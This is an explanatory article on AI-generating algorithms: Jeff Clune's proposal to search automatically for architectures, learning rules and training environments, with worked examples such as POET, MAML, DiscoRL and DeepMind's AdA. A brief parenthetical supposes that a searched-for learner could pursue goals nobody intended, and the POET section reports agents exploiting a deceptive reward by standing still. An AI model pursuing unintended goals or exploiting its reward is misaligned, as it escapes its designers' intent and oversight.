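# AI-generating algorithms: growing general AI by automated search, and whether the result would be safe

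## What is an AI-generating algorithm?

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) learns how to produce general AI, with people designing as little of the result as possible. Jeff Clune proposed the idea in *AI-GAs* (2019). By general AI he meant, roughly, AI at least as smart as humans, and he declined to define it further. Most AI researchers at the time were inventing parts of an intelligent machine, one part per paper. Clune wanted an automated search to find the parts and to invent the worlds in which the machine would learn. He still works on the idea, which he also calls "self-improving AI" in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, and he has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, that focuses on it.

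### What people design and what the machine learns

The proposal is easiest to understand by comparison with how people train ordinary AI systems. Nearly all such systems today are neural networks, which consist of connected layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The first layer receives data as numbers, each unit combines the signals it receives and passes on a result, and the last layer gives the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model, in which early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. Training finds the weights that encode the edge detector, so no programmer writes it.

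The network's architecture is how many layers it has, which units connect to which, and what operations they perform. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, an architecture that people designed. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network give more influence to the relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence.

A learning rule is the procedure that changes the network in response to experience. The usual one is gradient descent. The designers first choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For each weight, the computer then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

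new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. Training repeats this for every weight in the network, over many examples. The rule works on many kinds of problems, but people chose both the rule and the step size.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to solve problems that have no worked examples to imitate. An agent, here a program, observes the state of an environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a racing game. The state includes the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, changing speed and braking, and the reward is one at the finish and zero everywhere else. A discount factor, a number below one, shrinks the reward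 for every step of delay, so finishing sooner is worth more. With a factor of 0.99, finishing is worth about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.13 after 200.

In all these cases the machine learns only the weights. People supply the architecture, the learning rule and the tasks, all of which an AI-GA would learn too.

### The manual path and the AI-GA path

Clune calls the usual approach to AI research the manual path. It has two phases, although he thinks researchers rarely mention the second. In the first, they discover the components that intelligence might require. He lists more than fifty candidates, including attention, memory modules and methods of exploration, and calls the list very partial. In the second, someone has to combine the right versions of all these components into one working machine, which could be harder than finding them. A module may work well with some components and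 badly with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting, opaque parts would be very hard to debug. The notable combinations Clune could cite in 2019 joined around six to thirteen components. He thought the full job might need something like the Apollo program, whereas scientists mostly advance by working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

On the AI-GA path, researchers would stop looking for the components and build an algorithm that finds them. Clune divides the work into what he calls three pillars:

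1. Learning the architecture, so that a search over network layouts replaces the human designer.
2. Learning the learning rule, so that the system discovers how its agents should learn.
3. Generating the training environments, so that the system invents its own tasks, along with the rewards that define success in them.

Clune considered the last of these the least studied and probably the hardest.

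An AI-GA would not start from nothing. Researchers might still supply the kinds of artificial neuron, for example, or the rule by which an agent that does well in one environment gets to try another. Clune's hypothesis is that they would need fewer such ingredients than the manual path needs components. He adds that if the manual path turned out to require only a few simple principles, with the machine learning everything else, it would look more like an AI-GA. This is a rather generous way to draw the boundary, since it hands the manual path's best possible outcome to the other side. It seems more useful to think of a scale, running from systems that people mostly design to systems that a search mostly finds. (Clune also mentions a "mimic path", on which neuroscientists copy animal brains in as much detail as they can, and expects it to be slow because it reproduces detail that something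 simpler could replace.)

Today's large language models are partly designed by hand and partly learned. People designed the transformer and chose gradient descent, and the models learn first from enormous amounts of mostly human-made data, a stage known as pretraining. A pretrained model that can be adapted to many uses is called a foundation model. In a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Clune added pretraining on human data to his scheme as a fourth pillar, which he regards as an optional way to speed up everything else. He argued that a model that has learned only from human data is unlikely to produce a cure for cancer, because humans do not know one. It would have to run experiments and learn from them, and he expected the original pillars to matter for that. He called the combination "GPT inside of an AIGA". He also said that without human data the process might produce intelligence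 that looks much less like ours.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

AI-generating algorithms are modeled on life on Earth. Over many generations, evolution changed the genes that shape animal brains. Each brain then learned, within a single life, things that no gene specifies. Clune describes evolution as an outer loop, a slow search that changes the learner. An animal's learning during its lifetime is the inner loop.

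The outer loop is far less efficient than the inner loop. Evolution took billions of years to produce humans, but a doctor can learn to recognise a new disease from very few cases. An AI-GA's outer loop could likewise be hugely wasteful, as long as the agents it produced learned quickly.

Machine learning already has a small-scale version of this arrangement called meta-learning, which trains a system to become better at learning new tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz describe it as two nested problems. The outer loop controls φ, which could be, for instance, the network's starting weights. For each task T in a family of tasks, the inner loop starts from φ and trains on a few examples of T to produce adapted weights θ′. The outer loop searches for the φ that gives θ′ the lowest average loss across the family, measured on examples that the inner loop did not train on. A φ that performs badly before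 the inner loop runs can therefore still score well if training from it produces good results.

Their example is a set of animal photographs with only ten pictures of each species, too few to train a network properly from scratch. But telling cats from dogs takes many of the same skills as telling cats from horses, such as finding the animal in the picture and attending to the shape of its ears and nose. The outer loop can build these shared skills into φ. An AI-GA would extend φ to cover the architecture and the learning rule as well. It would also need an environment generator to invent the tasks, since otherwise a person would still have to choose the family that T comes from.

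The inner loop can differ from ordinary training. In some of the systems Clune describes, the weights stay fixed throughout an agent's lifetime, and the agent learns through changes in the activity of its units, much as a person can hold a new phone number in mind for a minute.

Clune relies heavily on the example of biological evolution. He writes that having a system learn as much as possible is the only approach we can be certain works, because it has already worked once. Evolution is good evidence that an unintelligent search can produce general intelligence under the right conditions, but much weaker evidence that anyone could get enough computation to do it again. Clune grants that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", but he is betting that researchers can work out which ingredients mattered and leave out the rest. He does not claim to know all of those ingredients.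 Evolution on Earth is also a single case, so we can infer little from it about how often such a process produces anything intelligent.

Clune asks people not to call the proposal an "evolutionary approach", even though his argument relies heavily on evolution. His main reason is that the outer loop can use any search method that is up to the job. It could mutate and select candidates as evolution does, but it could also use gradient descent, following the slope of the loss back through the agent's whole learning process. He also feared that the many machine learning researchers who had written off evolutionary methods by 2019 would dismiss his idea by association. Only the first reason bears on what an AI-GA is, and it seems right, because the definition depends on what the outer loop learns and not on how it searches.

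### Open-ended search

Clune also wants to borrow evolution's open-endedness. An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of things, as evolution still produces new species after about 3.5 billion years. Human culture is his other example, because answers in science keep raising new questions. Most machine learning is instead what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search. The designers set an objective, and the algorithm makes smaller and smaller gains towards it until running it longer adds nothing of interest. Clune told TalkRL that when he began his PhD he knew of no algorithm worth running for more than a day or two, and that by 2023 some were worth running for months.

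Part of the explanation seems to be that solutions create new problems. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of trees, which were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and which made the giraffe's way of life possible. A search through a fixed set of possibilities has no such source of novelty. If the task is to explore a maze, even an algorithm that rewards only new behaviour will run out of interesting places to go.

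Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, had tried for decades to produce open-endedness. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's virtual world from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed inside a shared computer memory. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. A later world, Geb, passed a statistical test for open-endedness, but Stanley and colleagues judged that every such world still fell far short of nature. They thought the test might therefore be missing something, and they suspected that any judgement of what counts as an innovation is partly subjective. Clune's informal standard is that he will know open-endedness when he sees it.

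The essay by Stanley and colleagues is the closest precursor to the AI-GA proposal. They present open-endedness as a grand challenge for computer science and a possible path to AI, because the process that produced the brain may be simpler to describe than the brain itself. They did not think an open-ended process had to be evolutionary, since a single human mind seems able to keep inventing.

An AI-GA need not be open-ended. Clune imagines one that would halt once it had produced an AI that could pass the Turing Test, in which a machine has to converse well enough for people to take it for a human. An open-ended search also need not be an AI-GA, since an algorithm could keep inventing new music forever without producing anything intelligent.

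Still, Clune thinks the open-ended version is more likely to produce general AI, because selecting directly for intelligence works poorly when the search starts far from it. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores couldn't guide the search until it had already produced something about as clever as a child. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction instead, and human intelligence emerged as a by-product.

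In the version Clune thinks most promising, nobody specifies the intelligence they want or its values. This raises the questions of whether such a process could work with the computing power people will actually have, and whether what it produced would be safe. Clune was optimistic about the first. He thought the AI-GA path was somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He was much more worried about safety, and called his own path more dangerous than the manual one.

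## How would the three pillars work, and why might they succeed?

Researchers had built small versions of all three pillars by 2019, so we can look at how each one works before asking whether they could together produce general AI.

### Searching for an architecture

Architecture search was the most developed pillar when Clune wrote. A program generates a network layout, trains a network with it, and scores the network. It then uses the scores to choose which layouts to keep and what to try next.

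*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that illustrates how much of a network's design can be automated. The task was CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs that a network must sort into ten classes. The search designed two small modules called cells, and a fixed blueprint stacked copies of them into a full network. Each cell has five nodes. For each node, the search picks two inputs, which can be earlier nodes or the outputs of the previous two layers, and two operations to apply to them from a menu of eleven. Multiplying the options together gives roughly 10^16 ways to fill in one cell, although some of these are duplicates.

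Scoring the candidates takes the most computing time. The final network trains for 600 passes through the data, which is far too slow to repeat for every candidate. The usual shortcut is to train a smaller version for 100 passes and treat its accuracy as an estimate. Such and colleagues made scoring much faster by training the candidates briefly on artificial images. They drew 800 layouts at random, scored each one this way, and fully trained the best. That network got 3.84% of the test images wrong, against 3.88% for a random search that used real images. The difference is within the noise, but the search took 0.67 days on a graphics processor, compared with 10 days using real images. The quick scores were a fairly rough guide to the usual, slower estimate. Their rank correlation with it was 0.36 across all layouts and 0.56 among the better half, where 1 would mean that the two rankings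 agree perfectly.

Random sampling is about the crudest way to choose candidates. An evolutionary search would instead mutate the high-scoring layouts and drop the weak ones. In either case people still choose the menu of operations, the size of the cell and the blueprint, so the search fills in a template, and an AI-GA would need a much looser one. Clune wants searches that can include networks made of many specialised modules, as animal brains are, and he expected computing power to grow until this became routine. Existing results gave him some support, since by 2019 automated searches had beaten the best human designs on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a larger image benchmark that researchers had spent years tuning their networks for.

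### Learning the learning rule

Meta-learning comes in two main families. The best-known member of the first is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which keeps gradient descent as the inner loop and learns the weights from which it starts. For a task T, one step from the shared starting weights φ gives adapted weights θ′:

θ′ = φ − (step size × slope of T's loss at φ)

As in meta-learning generally, the outer loop searches for the φ that gives θ′ the lowest average loss across the tasks. It does this by tracing the gradient of the loss back through the inner step, calculating how a small change in φ would change the weights that the step produces.

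A toy example shows why this differs from ordinary training. Suppose a network has a single weight w and faces two tasks, with a loss of w² on the first and 4(w − 1)² on the second. The ideal weights are 0 and 1. Without further training, the best single weight for both tasks is 0.8, which is closer to the second task's ideal because the same error produces a larger loss there. With a step size of 0.1, MAML instead gives a starting weight of 0.2. Its average loss is much higher before any learning (1.3 against 0.4) but lower after one step on whichever task comes up (0.064 against 0.208). One step covers 80% of the distance to the ideal weight on the second task but only 20% on the first, so it helps to start closer to the ideal weight for the first task, which is slower to learn.

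The second family uses recurrent networks, which feed their own activity at one moment back in as an input at the next:

next activity = f(current activity, new input; weights)

The outer loop trains the network's weights. Within a task, the weights stay fixed and the network learns only through changes in its activity. For example, an agent might face two slot machines with unknown payouts, with a new pair in every task. If its inputs include its last action and the reward, outer training can find weights that make it try both machines for a while and then settle on the better one, although nobody programmed that strategy. Clune reports that networks of this kind learned to balance exploring against exploiting on simple tasks. They also passed tests meant to detect planning with an internal model of the world, though he calls the tests imperfect. Hoppmann and Scholz treat RL², one of the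 first such systems, as the landmark of this family, and MAML as the landmark of the other.

Both families can in theory encode any learning algorithm. That is a fact about what the networks could represent, and it doesn't tell us that training would find anything good. The recurrent family seems closer to what an AI-GA needs, since MAML leaves gradient descent in place and a recurrent network could come up with something better. (It could also come up with a learner that pursues goals nobody intended.)

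A lot depends on what Clune calls the "materials" of the network. Ordinary networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to add units that control how much other parts of the network learn, and to let the outer loop train those units too. Clune's group reported that a method of this type, ANML, could learn 600 tasks in sequence.

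The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. The outer loop often has to compute gradients back through an agent's entire lifetime, which limits the length of the lifetimes and the difficulty of the tasks. Someone also has to supply the tasks, a job the third pillar would automate.

### Why not just reward intelligence?

If we know what we want an agent to do, we can search for training data that teach it to do that. Clune calls this the target-task approach. One example is Generative Teaching Networks, by Such and colleagues, in which a generator network takes random numbers and a label, such as "7", and produces an artificial image. A new learner trains on a few batches of these images and is then tested on real ones. The outer loop differentiates the test loss through the learner's whole training and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the generator.

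On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, learners trained for 32 steps on the artificial images beat learners trained for 32 steps on real ones. The artificial digits were often recognisable but didn't look realistic. The artificial CIFAR10 images were unrecognisable to people, but networks still learned from them. Each round used a learner with new random weights and a newly chosen architecture, so the generator had to produce images that would teach many different networks. The same images could therefore be used to test architectures with little compute during the architecture search.

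Clune thinks that making general intelligence the target of the search would fail, partly because there is no agreed definition or measure of it. Even a perfect measure would make a sparse reward, meaning one that stays at zero almost everywhere, as IQ scores would for bacteria. The reward would probably also be deceptive, meaning that changes that raised the score would lead the search into a dead end. In his example, rewarding engineers for heating food faster and faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came out of radar.

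Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, deals with deception by ignoring the goal. It rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour, and it can solve mazes in which heading for the exit leads into a dead end. But it puts no pressure on agents to do anything well. Quality-diversity algorithms, which Clune helped to develop, also select for performance. MAP-Elites, one of the first, might sort robot designs into a grid by height and weight and keep the fastest walker in each square. It copies one of these robots, alters the copy slightly, checks which square the copy belongs in, and replaces the robot already there if the copy is faster.

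The altered robot can land in a different square from the original, so a trick that first appeared in tall, thin robots can spread to short, heavy ones. Clune calls this goal switching. It helps because a design that has stopped improving may only need an idea from another design, and nobody can predict which one. He credits Go-Explore, an enhanced version of the method, with greatly improving performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

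All of this happens within one fixed environment. Clune makes the same criticism of self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play has produced superb Go players, but no amount of Go will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. An agent can learn those skills only if the environment changes as well.

### POET, a worked example

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network controls the walker's hips and knees. The walker gains reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

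A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the size and number of its stairs and the roughness of the ground. Every course has its own agent. POET starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

1. It trains each agent on its own course. The method tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's weights and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well.
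2. At intervals, it looks for courses whose agents score 200 or more. It copies these courses and mutates the copies, for instance by making the gaps a little wider, to produce up to 512 candidates.
3. It runs a copy of the parent course's agent on each candidate, and keeps the candidate only if the score falls between 50 and 300. Anything lower is too hard for now, and anything higher is too easy.
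4. It ranks the surviving candidates by novelty, measured as the average distance between a candidate's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
5. It tries the agents from all the other courses on the most novel candidates, and gives each candidate the agent that does best there. The candidate must then pass the 50-to-300 test again, in case one of the newcomers found it easy.
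6. It removes the oldest courses once there are more than 20.

POET also keeps testing every agent on every other active course, and replaces a course's current agent whenever another does better on it. This is goal switching again, but here the goals are courses the algorithm invented.

In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along on bent knees, which worked well enough. POET copied the course and added small stumps. The agent on the new course kept tripping, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved it back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffling agent and went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the shuffling agent stayed on its knees and reached 309. Moves like this were common. Each run tested visiting agents against a resident almost 19,000 times, and the visitors won about half the time.

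Wang and colleagues then tested whether simpler methods could match POET. They took three hard courses that it had invented and solved, and trained new agents on them directly. In five attempts per course, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The reward was deceptive. Agents lost 100 points for falling but none for stopping, so they learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out.

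They also tried a hand-made curriculum that started from flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards the target course, with the same computing budget as POET. It often succeeded on the easiest of the target courses but failed on the harder ones.

Both comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose the tests afterwards, since an open-ended algorithm has no preset goal, and that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular course a person picks in advance. Comparing POET with a version that could not move agents between courses gives cleaner evidence, because both versions could invent their own courses. Courses counted as "extremely challenging" if they combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, all beyond the levels in the standard version of the task. POET created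 and solved such courses in all three of its runs, while the version without transfers solved none.

So the experiment supports the fairly specific claim that pursuing many problems at once and sharing solutions between them can reach skills that a direct route misses. It is much weaker evidence for open-endedness. The numbers that describe a course have maximum values, so POET would eventually run out of harder courses to invent, and it could never invent a door or a game of chess. People also chose the walker's body, the reward, the network's architecture and the training method, so POET tests the third pillar without the other two. Its developers called it a foundation. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, starts by acknowledging that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

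### What should the generator aim for?

To get past the limited supply of obstacle courses, Clune proposes letting a neural network generate the environments. In principle, such a network could produce anything from labelled images to a virtual world with sound and touch. He calls a generator that can create any possible learning environment "Darwin Complete", by analogy with a Turing-complete computer, which can run any program. He concedes that a generator this flexible might be useless in practice, because nearly all the worlds it could make would be worthless and the search might never find the others. Restricting it to worlds with realistic physics would help, and would also make the skills learned there more likely to carry over to the real world.

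In either case the generator needs a reward, and Clune says he doesn't know what it should be. His best candidate would reward the generator for a new environment that meets two conditions. First, agents from earlier environments should learn to do well in it faster than agents that start from scratch. This rules out worlds that are difficult in arbitrary ways, such as one whose only challenge is to guess a random thousand-digit password, because earlier experience wouldn't help. Second, the agents from earlier environments should have something to learn there, which rules out worlds that are trivial or hopeless. POET's 50-to-300 rule does this more crudely.

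A generator could meet both conditions without leading to general AI. For example, it could produce an endless series of platform games, each with one new kind of jump. Each game would reuse old skills and leave a little more to learn, but none would require language or mathematics. Clune suggests adding a pressure towards generalists, agents that can cope with as many environments as possible. That might help, but a generalist at platform games is still far from general AI. Clune presents all these ideas as a starting point for experiments and expects that none will simply work as stated.

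A more basic objection is that the third pillar might be as hard as the whole problem. A generator that has to invent tasks to teach an agent philosophy or physics may seem to need an understanding of those subjects already. Clune replies that evolution worked without any understanding, because new species kept creating openings for others, as trees did for giraffes. In general, posing a problem can be much easier than solving it. POET's generator, for example, uses no knowledge of walking. It changes some numbers at random and checks whether the result is useful.

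This reply seems right that a generator need not be intelligent. But the check that decides which environments to keep still has to be good, and nobody knew how to write one for anything beyond obstacle courses. Clune bets that finding a general principle for good environments will be easier than building the full curriculum by hand. He could well be right, but the problem may still be very hard.

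Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in *How architecture search, meta learning, and environment*, an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought AI-GAs were a natural plan given the growth in computing power, but suspected that the real world's complexity had been crucial to evolution's success and would be very difficult to simulate. Clune's paper suggests giving the generator access to the internet so that it can build tasks from real images, videos and textbooks, which would partly address this worry. This would probably help a great deal, but it relies on what people have already made, so the result would be closer to the hand-designed end of the scale.

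### Could this path get there first?

Clune's main argument for AI-GAs comes from the history of machine learning. For decades, computer vision relied on feature detectors that people designed by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, with a learned component on top. From about 2012, networks that learned the features themselves performed better. The same shift happened in speech recognition and translation. Clune expects that learned architectures and learning rules will likewise replace the ones people invent.

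The trend may not carry over. Automated search suits truck recognition because the task takes a huge number of small facts about what trucks look like, and a computer can test a candidate detector in a moment. But a learning rule can be as short as the one line of gradient descent, and testing one takes a full training run. People may therefore have a much better chance of inventing a good learning rule than of writing a good truck detector. Developments since 2019 mostly fit this, as the leading models still use an architecture and a learning rule that people chose.

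Hoppmann and Scholz, however, observe that large foundation models increasingly show abilities that researchers once needed purpose-built training to produce, though they say it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. A language model that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt learns with fixed weights, much as the recurrent networks do, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses. Some of the second pillar seems to have emerged this way in a network that people designed.

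Clune's other favourite argument is that evolution has already produced general intelligence. That is only one case, and it is subject to a selection effect that Richard Ngo describes in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Only generally intelligent creatures ask how general intelligence arose, so they will always find that their own ancestors' environment was good enough, however rare such environments are. Ngo takes seriously what he calls the hard paths hypothesis, that most environments, even complex ones, leave learners stuck with narrow skills. He lists features of human prehistory that may have mattered, including large groups, long childhoods, cooked meat and dexterous fingers, and asks what would happen if other species had as many neurons as we do without needing extra energy. He expects most would still not become generally intelligent within about a hundred million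 years. This is an intuition about a thought experiment, so it can't settle much, but it does show how little we can infer from the human case about how likely other environments are to produce general intelligence.

Some replies to Ngo's essay argued that environments were not the real constraint. One commenter pointed out that nobody had ever failed to solve Go because they lacked a good Go simulator. Ngo answered that the important question was whether better environments would bring general AI closer. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

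Others brought up GPT-3, a language model that had acquired a wide range of human-like concepts from text alone, and Ngo agreed that it made the environment look less important than he had thought. The far more general language models built since then strengthen the point. But they give little support to the purest form of Clune's proposal, because text is an environment that humans spent thousands of years building.

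The forecast depends mostly on computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that simple methods able to use huge amounts of computation tend to work best in the long run, and Clune thinks AI-GAs are methods of this sort. They would also need huge amounts. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly seven years on a single core, and produced a set of agents that could walk across a two-dimensional landscape. Clune predicts that leaving out the inessential parts of evolution will cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but POET is too small a test to provide much evidence about that.

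He accepts that the manual path makes better use of limited computing power, and he expects it to produce more useful systems in the near and medium term. He writes that he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would win if vastly more computation became available overnight. In the abstract of a talk from the same year, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, he stated without qualification that AI-GAs are the fastest path to truly powerful AI, but the paper's more hesitant forecast is easier to defend.

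## How much of the proposal has been built?

Researchers have made progress on all three pillars since 2019, but nobody has combined them into one system that produces general AI. Automated search has succeeded most clearly at finding learning rules.

### A learning rule found by search

A team at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule that a computer had found (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). People who write such rules usually decide what the agent should predict, for example how much reward will follow each action, and supply a formula for correcting the predictions. DiscoRL replaces the formula with a neural network, which takes in what the agent did, what reward it received and what it predicted, and outputs targets for its future behaviour and predictions. The agent then takes an ordinary gradient step to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

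The outer loop trains the rule itself. It works out how a small change to the rule would have affected the reward that agents earned after learning from it:

new rule weights = old rule weights + (step size × slope of the agents' later reward)

The rule starts out random, so at first it teaches the agents nothing useful. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the same rule, and the search uses their combined results to improve it. Oh and colleagues also had the agents make extra predictions and let the search determine what these were about. Some came to be about large future rewards, and others about how random the agent's future choices would be.

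So the search found the targets that the agent was updated towards, but people still chose the update method, which was gradient descent.

The search produced the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Disco57 also trained new agents well on two collections not used in the search, ProcGen (arcade games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks). The team then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, named after its 103 environments, and tested the two versions on further games, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that the search found better rules when it used more, and more varied, environments. This fits Clune's view that the pillars depend on each other.

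Outside tests have been less flattering. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known rule that people designed about a decade earlier. These are the average final scores of five agents per game, where higher is better:

| Game | DQN | Disco103 | Rule learned from random worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
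| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

Disco103 won on two of the six. The comparison may be unfair to it, because the search had used agents that learned from images over up to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read short lists of numbers and trained for 4 million steps.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) also found mixed results on simple tasks. On a ball-catching game that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 against DQN's 0.77, but on a tracking task it scored 0.73 against DQN's 0.96. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN when Luo reversed the controls of another game, but the advantage disappeared once both methods could store the same amount of old experience. Disco103 looks like a good general-purpose rule, but these results don't suggest it makes hand-made rules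 obsolete.

The last column of the table comes from Gaspard's main experiment, which tested whether random neural networks could replace the human-designed games. In each generated game, the state is a list of 32 numbers and the agent has four actions. One random network computes the next state, and others determine the reward. Gaspard kept a game only if a standard learner could outperform simple strategies, such as always taking the same action. A search using sixteen of these games produced a rule that beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including the six that people designed.

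This is a single run of about 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for the best version of Disco57. But it gives some direct evidence on Shah's worry that a useful training world has to be as complex as the real one. Some of what the rule learned in very artificial worlds carried over to human games, though not enough to make it competitive.

A language model can also write candidate rules as code, and an evolutionary search can keep the best. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the rules found this way combined known mechanisms in new ways but contained no fundamentally new kind of update. None of this work appears to have been used to train the leading language models yet. Luo points out that reinforcement learning for language models uses rules such as PPO and GRPO, which people designed.

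### Does search design the leading models?

As far as public evidence shows, automated search does not design the architectures of leading language models. Raschka's comparison of language model designs, updated in April 2026, finds that recent open models are very similar in structure to GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Designers have changed how the models track word order and made attention more efficient, but the basic layout is still the transformer. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their designs, so they may have gone further with automated design than this evidence suggests.

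Automated search is now used to make models run more efficiently. The chipmaker NVIDIA used an evolutionary search to choose the types of layer in a family of small language models, described in *Nemotron-Flash* (2025). The options were attention and two alternatives that require less computation. The search trained each candidate briefly, measured how well it predicted text and how fast it ran, and repeatedly discarded the oldest designs.

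NVIDIA has also used search to shrink a much larger model. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) started from a trained model with 120.7 billion parameters (roughly, its weights). Many of its layers contain hundreds of small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only 22 of them for each piece of text. The program built slimmer versions of these layers and scored each one by swapping it into the model. It then solved an optimisation problem to choose one version per layer while limiting the computing resources needed to run the model. After each of three rounds, the team retrained the smaller model to imitate the original.

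The final model has 75.3 billion parameters and can serve about twice as many users on the same hardware, with a modest loss of accuracy. The search left some layers with 18 active experts and others with four, which a person probably wouldn't have done. But it was trimming a design that people had already made, and it kept that design's sequence of 88 blocks.

Language models have searched more freely, at a smaller scale. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a substitute for attention that needs less computation. Each copy had a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design and two reviewers criticised it. If the design passed, another agent wrote the code, and the system trained the new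 model from scratch. Agents whose designs had recently beaten the team's best got more turns, but the selection rule also gave turns to agents it had tried less often.

The best design adds a second, simpler memory to the one in the original design. Liu and colleagues found it using models with 150 million parameters, and it still beat the original in every category of test at 1.3 billion. Leading models are far larger than that, and many improvements seen at this size disappear in larger models. The search also couldn't change the network's overall depth or width.

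These agents read earlier results, form a hypothesis, say what would count against it and revise it after criticism, which is more like human research on the manual path than like evolution. This makes Clune's distinction between the manual path and AI-GAs harder to apply. Liu and colleagues' system is an early piece of an AI-GA if the defining feature is that people no longer find the components. But if the components must be found by a simple, unintelligent search, the system automates the manual path instead. The same ambiguity applies to agents that edit their own code.

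### Worlds for agents to learn in

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, is probably the closest anyone has come to making the 2019 proposal's three pillars work together. DeepMind trained it in XLand, a three-dimensional virtual environment that *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced. A program builds each task by combining a game, a world and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a second version of XLand, built for AdA, which adds rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might destroy both and create a purple cube. The task can hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment to discover them.

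AdA is a large version of the networks that learn with fixed weights. During training it gets one to six tries at each task. The world resets after every try but AdA's memory does not, so it can use what it learned on one try to do better on the next.

The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most tasks picked at random are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so the system estimated the agent's regret on each one, meaning the gap between its score and the best score it could have achieved. It kept an archive of the tasks with the highest regret, replacing the lowest whenever it found a task with higher regret. The archive served a similar purpose to POET's 50-to-300 rule, but POET made new courses by changing old ones, whereas AdA could only choose tasks from a pool generated in advance.

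AdA and human players attempted 30 hand-made tasks that neither had seen, and both improved at about the same rate from one try to the next. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right combination, and then repeated the solution more efficiently. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object to push another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, which suggests that the training worlds limited what AdA learned. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised its scores.

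AdA acquired its procedure for learning within a task through training, and its curriculum was automatic, but people designed the architecture and chose the reinforcement-learning rule that trained the weights. The architecture mattered a great deal, because a plain recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks.

The agent trained in XLand also stopped surprising people. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which is long by the field's earlier standards. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, attribute this plateau to the limited variety of XLand's tasks and the size of the network. The 25 billion tasks are all variations on moving and combining objects, so in an important sense they still seem to be one kind of task.

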